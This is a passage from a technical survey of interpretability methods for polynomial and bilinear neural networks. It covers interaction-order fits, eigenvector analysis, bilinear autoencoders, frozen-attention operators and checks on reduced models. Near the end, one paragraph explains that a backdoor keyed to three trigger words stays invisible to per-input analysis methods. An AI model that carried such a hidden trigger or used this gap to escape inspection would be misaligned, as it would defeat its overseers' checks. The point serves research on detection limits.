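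The best low-order fit depends on the input distribution. The best linear fit to $x^3$ is $3x$ for standard normal inputs and $0.6x$ for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. If $x$ can only be −1 or 1, the best fit is $x$, which is exact. A large linear Hermite coefficient may come entirely from cubic terms, so it doesn't prove that the network contains a linear mechanism. Real activations are also correlated. A change of coordinates can remove the correlations, but it mixes the features and changes which terms count as interactions.

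Hermite parts are also harder to compute. Odd powers such as $x^3$, $x^5$ and $x^7$ all contribute to the $\mathrm{He}_1$ part, so the truncated power-series pass discards terms needed to compute it. By Stein's lemma, the linear coefficients equal the average gradient of $f$ over normally distributed inputs, so they can instead be estimated by averaging gradients from backpropagation. But in a network of very high degree, a few extreme inputs can dominate the average, as they do for the Gaussian metric.

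### Low-order interactions in language models

Two studies of masked text provide the most direct evidence that low orders can be enough. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks random subsets of the words or sentences in one text and records a model's output each time. For that text, the output is a function of $n$ variables, one for each word or sentence, that are 0 or 1 depending on whether it is kept or masked. Any such function can be written as a polynomial in which no term repeats a variable, so degree and interaction order are the same.

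To find the best low-order fit, they use the Fourier transform for such functions. It recodes each choice as 1 or −1 and writes the output as a sum of products of these numbers. The products are orthogonal when all masks are equally likely, so they do the same job as Hermite polynomials. Suppose the output is 1 when the model sees both of two words and 0 otherwise, so that $f = m_1m_2$ with $m_i = 1$ for a visible word. Dropping the second-order term leaves 0, but the best first-order fit is

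$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 m_1 + \tfrac12 m_2,$$

which accounts for two thirds of the variance even though neither word has any effect alone.

For short inputs, Kang and colleagues could fit all interactions up to a given order. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, on movie reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the output's variance across random masks that the fit explains. A dash marks a fit they couldn't run.

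| Task and input length | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Review sentiment, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| Review sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |
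| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |

The first two or three orders of interaction describe sentiment well, but question answering much less well. People can answer every HotpotQA example using at most three sentences, yet on the shortest inputs, interactions among up to three sentences explain only 77% of the variance. A model can therefore have interactions of higher order than the number of facts its task requires.

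Longer texts have too many possible interactions to fit them all. SPEX chooses masks using an error-correcting code to identify the few large interactions without testing every one. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, it used about 82 coefficients and reached an $R^2$ of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the best first-order fit. But Kang and colleagues set the code to find interactions of up to about five inputs, because they expected most to be smaller. The search therefore can't rule out larger interactions, which may account for some of the unexplained variance.

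Rare high-order interactions can also decide an answer. When GPT-4o mini got a simplified trolley problem wrong, SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the well-known version of the puzzle.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that, on samples of sentiment analysis and image captioning, when an interaction had one of the largest Fourier coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one of its inputs did too. The method first fits decision trees, which learn such nested interactions easily, and then reads the interactions off the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally accurate explanations, and about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full fit.

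However, some of this nesting comes from the Fourier transform itself. If an output is 1 only when five particular words are all visible, it is a single order-5 term in the original 0s and 1s. Its Fourier transform has 32 coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the five words, so it would score 100% on the nesting measure without having any lower-order mechanism. Butler and colleagues tested artificial functions made of a few five-way Fourier interactions without their subsets, and the decision trees did poorly on them.

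The same method can treat attention heads as inputs and switch them off at random. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Butler and colleagues measured how accuracy on history questions depended on 96 heads in three neighbouring layers. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. Dropping high-order interactions between heads would therefore probably lose more of the variation in deeper layers than near the input.

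These results support low-order explanations of a single text, but not a low-degree approximation of the whole network. Each function's only input is which words of its text are unmasked, so the important interactions can differ between texts. A fit for one text also doesn't have to capture what happens when a different word takes the same position. A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a small error on the intact text, because random masks hide about half of the text and the intact text is only one of the $2^n$ cases in the average.

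### Evidence from the order of learning

Another argument for low orders is that networks learn simple statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers initially rely on the means and covariances of their inputs and use higher-order statistics only later in training. According to Chen and colleagues, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) studied this preference by Taylor-expanding the loss. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) illustrates the same sequence with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. Its updates first depend on means and variances, and third-order statistics then bring further improvement.

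This is weak support for truncating a trained model, since higher-order statistics matter later in training. If anything, it suggests that truncation should work better on early checkpoints than on the final one. The order of a statistic is also different from the degree of a function. A classifier can use only means and covariances to tell images apart and still compute a high-degree polynomial of each image.

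### Redwood Research's attempt in 2022

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt give more detail on Redwood's unpublished attempt to split language models into terms of increasing order. Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this case because it accounts for a relatively large part of the models' loss, not because he expected it to be easy to explain.

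The first-order terms described how each word separately affected the prediction. Second- and third-order terms adjusted the result for combinations of words. Greenblatt read large amounts of web text to work out what each term did, and looked for terms he could simplify or set to zero. He says the method worked better on polynomial language models, which made some of the decompositions easier, although Riggs understood this as work on ordinary networks.

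Greenblatt ran into two problems. By the fifth order, the tensor expressions had become so complicated that they were hard to compute efficiently, and the team spent a lot of effort on code for this. The second problem, which had already appeared at lower orders, was that the model combined many small heuristics, such as attending more to a capitalised word and then subtracting part of that effect elsewhere. Greenblatt found no simple way to write these down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

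He still thinks the approach was somewhat promising, but he doubts that orders of interaction are a natural way to divide up what a language model does. The team was also losing confidence in mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Around December 2022, Shlegeris reconsidered whether the field deserved so much of their effort, and Redwood moved towards other work.

This is a recollection from years later, and the podcast gives no figures for how much of the prediction each order explained. For a polynomial model, a power-series pass can now measure each degree's share of the prediction on any text, even beyond degree 5, without building the large tensors that slowed Redwood down. But the pass only returns the value of each degree's contribution, so the second- and third-order terms would be as hard to interpret as they were in 2022.

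## Analysing one layer or one input at a time

An analyst can describe part of the network exactly instead of approximating all of it by order truncation. One option is to analyse a single bilinear layer, which is only quadratic in its own input, however deep in the network it sits. Another is to run the model on one text and fix some of the multiplied factors at their values on that text, which lowers the degree of the remaining polynomial.

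### One output direction of one layer

A bilinear layer with $d$ outputs computes $d$ quadratic polynomials. Choosing an output direction $u$ combines them into one. For example, $u$ could be the unembedding vector of a token, or the difference between two such vectors. Contracting $u$ with the layer's third-order tensor $A$ gives a matrix:

$$Q_{jk} = \sum_i u_i A_{ijk}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q = L^\top \mathrm{diag}(D^\top u)\,R.$$

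The second form needs only the three weight matrices, so there is no need to build $A$. Symmetrising $Q$ and finding its eigenvectors then gives

$$S = \tfrac12(Q+Q^\top) = \sum_i \lambda_i v_iv_i^\top, \qquad u\cdot B(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where $B(x)$ is the layer's output. The eigenvectors $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The final sum has no cross terms, so each eigenvector's contribution can be studied separately.

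Take a layer with two outputs,

$$y_1 = (x_1+2x_2)(3x_1-x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2(x_1-2x_2).$$

To find out when the first output is larger, choose $u = (1,-1)$. This gives

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\5&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $S$ are 4 and −1, with eigenvectors $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$, so

$$y_1-y_2 = \tfrac45(2x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac15(x_1-2x_2)^2.$$

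For every input, the first output is larger exactly when $|2x_1+x_2|$ is more than half of $|x_1-2x_2|$. Keeping only the first eigenvector preserves 94% of the squared norm of $S$, but the truncated difference can never be negative. At $x = (1,-2)$, for example, it is 0, while the true difference is −5.

### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues applied this method to classifiers with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output. They trained the classifiers on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Because the bilinear layer is the only nonlinear one, the analysis covers the entire network, and the embedding turns each eigenvector back into an image.

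In the digit classifier, the leading positive eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits. The first two for a 5 match its top stroke at different heights, and the next two match its lower part. The clothing classifier has edge detectors instead, such as one for the gap between trouser legs. Negative eigenvectors can also decide a prediction. One badly drawn 5 got similar positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, and the model classified it correctly because the negative contributions to 5 were the smallest.

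Each digit has up to 512 eigenvectors in these models, but keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were similar across five training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the model's size.

These results depend on how the models were trained. Without noise added to the training images, the eigenvectors pick up isolated pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduces the number of important eigenvalues. The paper is inconsistent about whether noise does too. The main text reports that more noise lowers the rank, but the appendix reports that it increases the number of important eigenvalues.

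Two experiments tested whether the eigenvectors actually describe the computation. The first used a task from a public interpretability challenge, where the correct label is "true" if an image resembles a particular image of the digit 1 or its photographic negative. The original network wasn't bilinear, so the researchers trained a bilinear one on the same task. It had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden target. A squared projection suits this task because it responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

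In the second experiment, they used the weights to build masks that push the prediction towards a chosen digit when added to an image. For each of the ten leading positive eigenvectors, they computed a pattern that overlaps with it but not with the other nine. This required no training or forward passes. The masks reduced accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did, and increased the share of images misclassified as the chosen digit.

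### A negation circuit in a language model

In a deeper model, an analyst first needs meaningful directions to use as $u$. Pearce and colleagues got theirs from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. Their model was a small six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs, trained on children's stories.

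If $e_a$ is the direction that reads off output feature $a$, and $f_b$ and $f_c$ are two input features, then

$$\tilde A_{abc} = \sum_{i,j,k} e_{ai}\,A_{ijk}\,f_{bj}\,f_{ck}$$

measures how strongly the pair $b, c$ drives $a$. The dictionaries have 2,048 features, which form about 2.1 million pairs. But only 30 features are active at any token, so at most 465 of those pairs contribute to a given output there.

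The circuit they describe is in layer 4. It computes a "not good" feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words. Its strongest interactions are between negation features and features for negative sentiment, while each kind has almost no effect alone. This is close to a logical AND. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and a short calculation shows why. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions of length 1,

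$$(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x) = \tfrac12\left(\frac{(a+b)\cdot x}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{(a-b)\cdot x}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

When only one of the two features is active, the squares cancel. A product of two features therefore produces a pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign. Values computed from only the two leading eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 at large activations. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

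A broader test covered many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On tokens where a feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance.

The number of eigenvectors needed also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights were the same throughout, so low rank here is partly a property of the directions the autoencoder found. Pearce and colleagues also warn that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, which may make them hard to interpret when many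 matter.

### What single-layer analysis misses

The input to a middle layer is the output of the layers before it, so in the twelfth layer of a bilinear stack, $v\cdot x$ is a polynomial of degree up to 2,048 in the network's input. An eigenvector has a clear algebraic role within that layer, but calling it a "negation direction" relies on texts where it is active, so the interpretation again depends on a dataset.

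Earlier layers may also be unable to produce most of the vectors that the eigenvectors describe. Suppose a first layer computes

$$h = (x_1^2,\; x_1x_2,\; x_2^2)$$

and a second computes $h_1h_3 - h_2^2$. Viewed alone, the second layer has eigenvalues ½, −½ and −1, so all three directions seem to matter. But its output is zero for every $x$.

Ranking directions in one layer by their eigenvalues has the same weakness as local SVD, because the size and order of the eigenvalues depend on the coordinates chosen for the bond below. Sylvester's law of inertia guarantees only that the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues stay the same when those coordinates change.

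Small errors can also become large when an analyst joins simplified layers together. Suppose each layer squares its input, and its simplified version gives a result 1% too large. Starting from 1, the correct output is 1 at every layer, but the simplified layers give $1.01^7$ after three layers, an error of about 7%, and $1.01^{4095}$, or about $5\times10^{17}$, after twelve. Residual connections make this less severe. For $y = x + cx^2$ with $x$ and $c$ positive, a small relative error in $x$ grows by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on the size of the quadratic term.

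### Naming a layer's inputs with quadratic features

Ordinary sparse autoencoders represent each feature as a direction, which doesn't suit a concept whose activations lie on a curve. A circle, for example, takes up two dimensions, and an autoencoder of this kind has to cover it with several separate features. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, instead used quadratic features, also called latents:

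$$z_i = x^\top W_i x, \qquad W_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,l_jr_j^\top,$$

where $l_j$ and $r_j$ are rows of two weight matrices $L$ and $R$, and $C$ mixes their products. The quadratic $x_1^2+x_2^2$ has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so one latent can cover all of it. The eigenvectors of $W_i$ give the directions that the latent uses.

The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $X = xx^\top$, which contains the products of all pairs of coordinates, as $\hat X = \sum_i z_iW_i$. Expanding the squared error avoids having to build either matrix:

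$$\|\hat X - X\|^2 = z^\top Kz - 2\|z\|^2 + \|x\|^4, \qquad K = C\,(LL^\top\odot RR^\top)\,C^\top.$$

The elementwise product in $K$ is the same kind that appears in the Gram recursion.

This choice of target fits a bilinear layer well, although the following step is a derivation and not something the autoencoder papers test. For an output direction with symmetrised matrix $S$, the layer computes the inner product of $S$ and $X$. Replacing $X$ with its reconstruction gives

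$$u\cdot B(x) = \langle S, X\rangle \approx \sum_i z_i\,\langle S,W_i\rangle.$$

Each latent then affects the output through one fixed number, with no pairs of latents to consider. The error is at most $\|S\|\,\|X-\hat X\|$.

Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Training used about 8 million tokens and took ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. They grouped latents that interact during reconstruction, combined each group into one quadratic form, and projected activations onto its three leading eigenvectors. In one group, the first digits of years lay on a circle. Roughly half of the 50 or so groups they looked at had some structure beyond straight lines, but the published pictures show the most interesting ones.

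*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three versions of the autoencoder on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The most restricted version gives each $W_i$ rank one. A "composite" version lets each latent combine a few rank-one pieces by keeping only 0.1% of the entries of $C$, and the third version is unrestricted. Reconstruction improved each time the restrictions were loosened. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but the unrestricted latents had high rank, so low rank appeared only when it was imposed during training.

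The same paper claims that rank-one quadratic latents are exponentially more selective than linear ones, by a factor of about $10^{56}$ in 1,024 dimensions. But it gets this factor by comparing $(w\cdot x)^2 > \tfrac12$ with $w\cdot x > \tfrac12$. The first condition requires $w\cdot x$ to be above 0.71 or below −0.71, so the difference comes entirely from the stricter threshold. A linear latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be active half as often as the quadratic one.

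Stability is a bigger practical problem. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. The space the latents covered together agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. Two analysts could therefore reconstruct a layer's inputs almost identically and still get different lists of features.

The latents also can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$, because both produce the same $xx^\top$. A bilinear layer without biases can't either, but the residual stream carries the sign to later layers. Using the lifted input would keep the sign. Neither paper tests how removing a latent changes the model's output, and Dooms and Gauderis leave tracing features through several layers to future work.

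### Freezing the attention patterns

To analyse a model on one text, we can record the attention weight $a_{ij}$ for every pair of positions and then treat these weights as constants. An attention head becomes

$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,OVx_j,$$

which is linear. Only the bilinear MLPs still multiply, so a block of degree 10 becomes a block of degree 2. Twelve blocks go from degree $10^{12}$ to $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. On the recorded text, the frozen model gives exactly the same output as the original.

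Freezing also works for components that aren't polynomials. Once recorded, softmax weights and the values that RMSNorm divides by are constants. The TinyLlama model that Pearce and colleagues converted kept its softmax attention, but freezing these values turns it into a polynomial for each text.

The frozen model shows how the information that attention moved gets combined, but it can't explain why attention moved it. Take a head with linear attention, tokens represented by single numbers and all weights equal to 1, so that one earlier token contributes

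$$y = (x_ix_j)\,x_j.$$

With $x_i = 2$ and $x_j = 3$, the attention weight is 6 and the output is 18. Freezing the weight at 6 gives the formula $6x_j$, which does not contain $x_i$, even though doubling $x_i$ would double the real output. If $x_j$ changes to 4, the frozen formula gives 24, but the real head gives 32.

The Gram recursion can compare two models with frozen attention on the same text, because a frozen attention layer is another linear step. But attention mixes positions, so the comparison needs the full Gram matrix over positions and features, which is small only for short texts.

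### One linear operator per input

Freezing every nonlinearity leaves a linear model. *TensorLens* does this for ordinary transformers, including their softmax attention, normalisation and MLPs:

- An attention head uses its recorded weights, as above.
- LayerNorm, a relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean, divides by its recorded standard deviation.
- An activation function $\phi$ multiplies each hidden value $z$ by the recorded ratio $\phi(z)/z$.

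Each component is now a matrix acting on all positions and features at once, and multiplying these matrices gives a single operator for the whole model. Leaving out biases,

$$F(X)_{ia} = \sum_{j,b} T_{iajb}\,X_{jb},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the output and input positions, and $a$ and $b$ the output and input features. The tensor $T$ has these four indices at any depth, because a product of matrices is still a matrix. The full tensor of a twelve-block polynomial transformer has $10^{12}+1$ indices. But $T$ is only valid for one input, and a new text needs a new $T$.

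Even with four indices, $T$ has 17 billion entries for 512 tokens at width 256. The researchers usually needed only one output position, which reduces this to 34 million. They ran the model once, stored the values to freeze, and computed the derivatives of the frozen model by automatic differentiation. They then reduced the block of features for each pair of positions to one number. One version takes the norm of the block. Another multiplies the block by the actual input and output vectors, so that the numbers for an output position add up to the squared length of its output vector. A third replaces the output vector with the unembedding vector of a chosen token, so that the numbers add up to that token's logit apart from biases.

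The version of *TensorLens* published at ACL 2026 describes the result as a richer representation than earlier ways of combining attention matrices. To test this, the researchers hid up to 30% of the input, starting with the tokens each method ranked as most important, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. A larger change means a better ranking. On the image model DeiT-Base, the variant that uses input and output vectors scored above 0.82, while eight earlier methods scored below 0.6. On the text model BERT, it scored above 0.158, compared with less than 0.09 for the earlier methods.

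The tensor's advantage mostly disappeared on models that predict the next token. For Pythia-1B, the best version of the tensor and the best simple average of attention-based weights both scored 3.708. For Phi-1.5, two of the simple averages did better than every version of the tensor. The researchers suggest that these models rely mostly on nearby tokens, which makes the test less informative.

They also tested whether an operator from a few texts carries over to others. For a relation such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace, they averaged the operators from three examples in Pythia-1B and applied the average to new examples. On most relations, its top prediction matched the model's more often than an existing linear method's did. On some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor, because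 the older method was designed for hidden states in the middle of a model but here started from the input embeddings.

A product can be frozen in more than one way. A bilinear layer can become $D\,\mathrm{diag}(Lx)\,R$, which freezes the left factor, or $D\,\mathrm{diag}(Rx)\,L$, which freezes the right one. Both give the correct output on the recorded input. But for $y = x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, the first assigns the whole output of 6 to $x_2$ and the second assigns it all to $x_1$. Averaging the two assigns 3 to each input, which is a reasonable convention, but the output alone doesn't determine the split.

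*TensorLens* also proves a bound on the operator's error when the input changes from $X$ to $X+\epsilon$:

$$\|T_X(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon)\| \le \|T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \|F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\|.$$

This guarantee is weak because its second term, the amount by which the real output changed, is by itself the error of predicting no change. In the attention example, moving $x_j$ from 3 to 4 changes the real output from 18 to 32. Predicting no change gives an error of 14, the frozen formula gives an error of 8, and a linear approximation using the derivative gives an error of 2. The frozen operator is useful because its contributions add up to the output, but the derivative is better for predicting the effect of a small change.

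Methods that analyse one input at a time can't rule out behaviour on other inputs. Suppose a backdoor adds a large multiple of $t_1t_2t_3$ to a logit, where each $t$ is 1 if a certain trigger word is present and 0 otherwise. On any text with at most one of the three words, the term and all its first derivatives are zero, so neither a frozen operator nor a gradient would reveal the backdoor, no matter how many such texts an analyst checked.

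### Restricting the input to a few directions

We can also make exact claims about an infinite set of inputs that doesn't include every possible input. One such set contains the inputs $x_0 + sp + tq$, where the starting point $x_0$ and the directions $p$ and $q$ are fixed, and $s$ and $t$ vary. On this set, the output is a polynomial in $s$ and $t$ of degree at most $n$, the network's maximum degree. The derivation below starts from standard facts about polynomials.

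A polynomial of degree $n$ has $n+1$ coefficients when the input is restricted to one direction and $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ when it is restricted to two. Two full blocks have degree 100, which gives 101 coefficients for one direction and 5,151 for two. Three directions give 176,851, and ten give about $5\times10^{13}$. An unrestricted input of width 256 gives about $3\times10^{90}$.

Along a line, the values at any 101 different points determine the 101 coefficients, but in floating-point arithmetic the choice of points strongly affects their accuracy. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 100 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval $[-1, 1]$, but its leading coefficient is $2^{99}$, or about $6\times10^{29}$. Rounding errors of $10^{-16}$ in values measured on that interval can therefore change a recovered coefficient by as much as $6\times10^{13}$.

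Complex numbers avoid this. With $N = n+1$, evaluate the network at $x_0 + \omega^k p$ for $k = 0,\dots,n$, where $\omega = e^{2\pi i/N}$, so that the multipliers are evenly spaced around the unit circle. A Fourier transform then recovers each coefficient:

$$c_m = \frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\omega^{-km}\,f(x_0+\omega^kp).$$

Every coefficient is now an average of the outputs, each multiplied by a number with absolute value 1, so if every output is accurate to within $\delta$, every coefficient is too.

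The running example shows how this works. Set $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = t$, so that

$$y = 3+5t-2t^2.$$

Three points would be enough, but four make the arithmetic easier. At $t = 1, i, -1, -i$ the outputs are $6$, $5+5i$, $-4$ and $5-5i$. Their average is 3, the constant coefficient. The weighted averages for $t$, $t^2$ and $t^3$ are 5, −2 and 0, confirming that there is no cubic term.

A polynomial transformer can run on complex inputs without changes to its weights, because it only adds and multiplies. However, some libraries take complex conjugates in dot products by default, and the code must avoid this. Rounding errors can still obscure coefficients much smaller than the largest outputs. Changing the circle's radius changes which coefficients are accurate, and arithmetic modulo a suitable prime gives exact results for all of them.

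For two directions, the same method needs $101^2 = 10{,}201$ evaluations on a grid. Of the coefficients, 5,050 belong to terms of degree above 100 and must be zero, which gives a check on the calculation. The terms that contain both $s$ and $t$ show exactly how the two directions interact. Along a single line, two logits can change order only at the roots of their difference, so an analyst can prove that one stays larger over an entire range by showing that the range contains no roots.

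The starting point can also be the residual stream before the last two blocks, with $p$ a feature direction from an autoencoder at one position. Then 101 forward passes through those blocks give the exact effect of adding any amount of that feature, with everything else in that stream held fixed. For a line that starts at the network's input, an exactly polynomial model of twelve blocks would need $10^{12}+1$ passes. Freezing its attention reduces this to 4,097 passes for one direction, or about 8.4 million coefficients for two. The result then describes the frozen model rather than the original.

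Internal directions are also more useful for language models. On a line between two token embeddings, usually only the endpoints correspond to real text, and two ordinary forward passes are enough to evaluate them.

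## Checking a reduced model against the original

An analyst who truncates a network or replaces part of it with a simpler component needs to know how closely the result matches the original. The analyst can compare the two networks' loss or accuracy on a task, their outputs on the same data, their weights, or their full tensors. Any of these comparisons can make a damaging change look harmless. Comparing weights or tensors can also make networks that compute the same function look different.

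### Comparing loss and outputs

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many answers. If compression turns 50 correct answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy doesn't change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this pattern in language models across several compression methods. They call the changed answers flips, and recommend reporting the share of flips and the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. Dooms and colleagues judged their truncated digit classifier by its accuracy and loss, so those results don't show how many individual predictions changed.

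The average KL divergence between a reduced model and the original doesn't determine how many predictions change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares 802 compressed or perturbed configurations with their originals, position by position on the same text. The share of positions where the most likely token changes follows a power law in the square root of the divergence, but the share at a given divergence depends on the text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so fewer tokens change than on natural text with the same average divergence. Anyone who has both models can count the changes directly.

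A reduced model that agrees with the original on familiar data may not agree with it on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. They simplified the second attention layer by projecting its queries and keys onto their leading singular directions. With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training set. It often disagreed with the original on new patterns, although the original was still almost perfect on them.

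Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to choose those directions. ODT uses only weights, but a simplification that needed no data also diverged from the original model. It put all of a head's attention on the highest-scoring key. The simplified model closely matched the original except on nesting deeper than in training, where it did slightly better, so anyone who studied it would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

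### Comparing weights

The usual way to compare weights is to flatten each model's matrices into one vector and take the cosine between the two vectors. This needs no data, but the weights can change in many ways without changing the function the model computes. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) describes three kinds of such changes: reordering hidden units, rescaling them and flipping signs.

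The running example, $(x_1+2x_2)(3x_1-x_2)$, has $L = (1,2)$, $R = (3,-1)$ and $D = 1$. Flipping the signs of both brackets or swapping them leaves the function unchanged, but the cosine between the old and new weights is $-14/16$ (about −0.88) after the flip and $3/16$ (about 0.19) after the swap. The cosine is more useful for comparing checkpoints from a single training run, because hidden units usually keep their order from one step to the next. It is a poor check on ODT, which changes the coordinates of every bond and then the sizes of the matrices.

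A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee a small loss. In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, Khilar (2026) compressed the attention output matrices of Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model, to a quarter of their dimension. Choosing the remaining directions jointly across layers gave a 37% lower weight error than an existing layer-by-layer method. But perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 159, compared with 50 for the layer-by-layer method, and the total error in the compressed layers' outputs on text was three times as large.

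Khilar attributes this to the residual stream. The joint method assumes that each layer passes only its chosen directions to the next, while in the real model every layer receives the full vector. A version with almost no coupling between layers should in theory reproduce the layer-by-layer method, but it still had a perplexity of 140, so the residual stream can't be the whole explanation.

### Comparing full tensors

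Tensor similarity, the cosine between two full tensors, does not change under reordering, rescaling or sign flips. But for deep networks, the layerwise version can score equal functions as different, as it did for the two forms of $x_1^2x_2^2$.

Tensor similarity also gives every logit the same importance, while the final softmax depends only on differences between logits. Suppose a network has two logits,

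$$y_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2, \qquad y_2 = 10x_1^2 - x_2^2.$$

Dropping $x_2^2$ removes only 1% of the tensor's squared norm, and the similarity to the original is 0.995. But the truncated network gives two equal logits on every input, because only the $x_2^2$ term differed between them. Subtracting the average logit from both before the comparison, which takes one linear change to the unembedding, would remove the shared $10x_1^2$ and reveal the problem.

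Centring the logits isn't enough for a language model, because only a few tokens are plausible at any position. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) ranked the directions of the final hidden state in ten models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. Moving the hidden state along the weakest 5% of these directions changed the centred logits less than random moves of the same length did. But on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much, because these directions carry much of the difference between the most likely tokens.

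This can happen because a squared distance between logits weights all pairs of tokens equally, while KL divergence, for small changes, weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, raising one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ gives a squared distance of $2\epsilon^2$ and a divergence of about $\epsilon^2/2$. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same distance but almost no divergence.

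When Xu truncated the unembedding by singular value, the logits changed less than under random truncation, but the loss rose more. ODT ranks the directions of the last bond by their squared effect on the logits, so using it to truncate a language model could have the same result. ODT's error bound wouldn't show this because it doesn't cover the loss.

### Known changes in one-layer networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on networks whose function changed in known ways during training. They compared every pair of saved checkpoints, so a period when the function is stable appears as a block of high similarity.

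The first network classified greyscale house-number digits with one bilinear layer of 256 hidden units. The researchers trained it on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time until it was training on all ten. Three more stages followed: further training on all ten digits as a control, training without 9s, and training with the 9s restored. Each stage lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the data.

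The network lost its ability to classify 9s when they were missing from the training data. Tensor similarity separated the stages with and without 9s much more clearly than weight cosine did, and also better than CKA, a standard measure of whether two models' outputs arrange the examples in similar ways. The separation was clearest in the slice of the tensor that computes the logit for 9. There, the network trained without 9s resembled the versions from before the digit was introduced and was orthogonal to the versions from all three stages that included it.

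Accuracy on 9s would also have revealed the forgetting, so this test mainly checks that the measure works. A harder test used a second network that started from different random weights. The researchers took its tensor after training on all ten digits, subtracted the tensor it had before learning 9, and compared the first network with the difference. The similarity fell when the first network forgot the 9s and recovered when they returned. Weight cosine isn't suited to this comparison because the hidden units of separately trained networks don't correspond.

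The second experiment used the network for addition modulo 113. The network almost immediately reached perfect accuracy on the 60% of number pairs used for training. Much later, its accuracy on the other 40% jumped from chance to perfect, a delay known as grokking. Networks of this kind solve the task by representing numbers as waves of particular frequencies. Both the frequencies and the tensor kept changing after the jump, and the frequencies settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps. The loss also kept falling until then, which was enough to show that training wasn't finished.

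Some of the change in the tensor may not affect the output for any valid input. On one-hot inputs, 12,656 of the 25,878 coefficients per output multiply products that are always zero, but tensor similarity includes them all.
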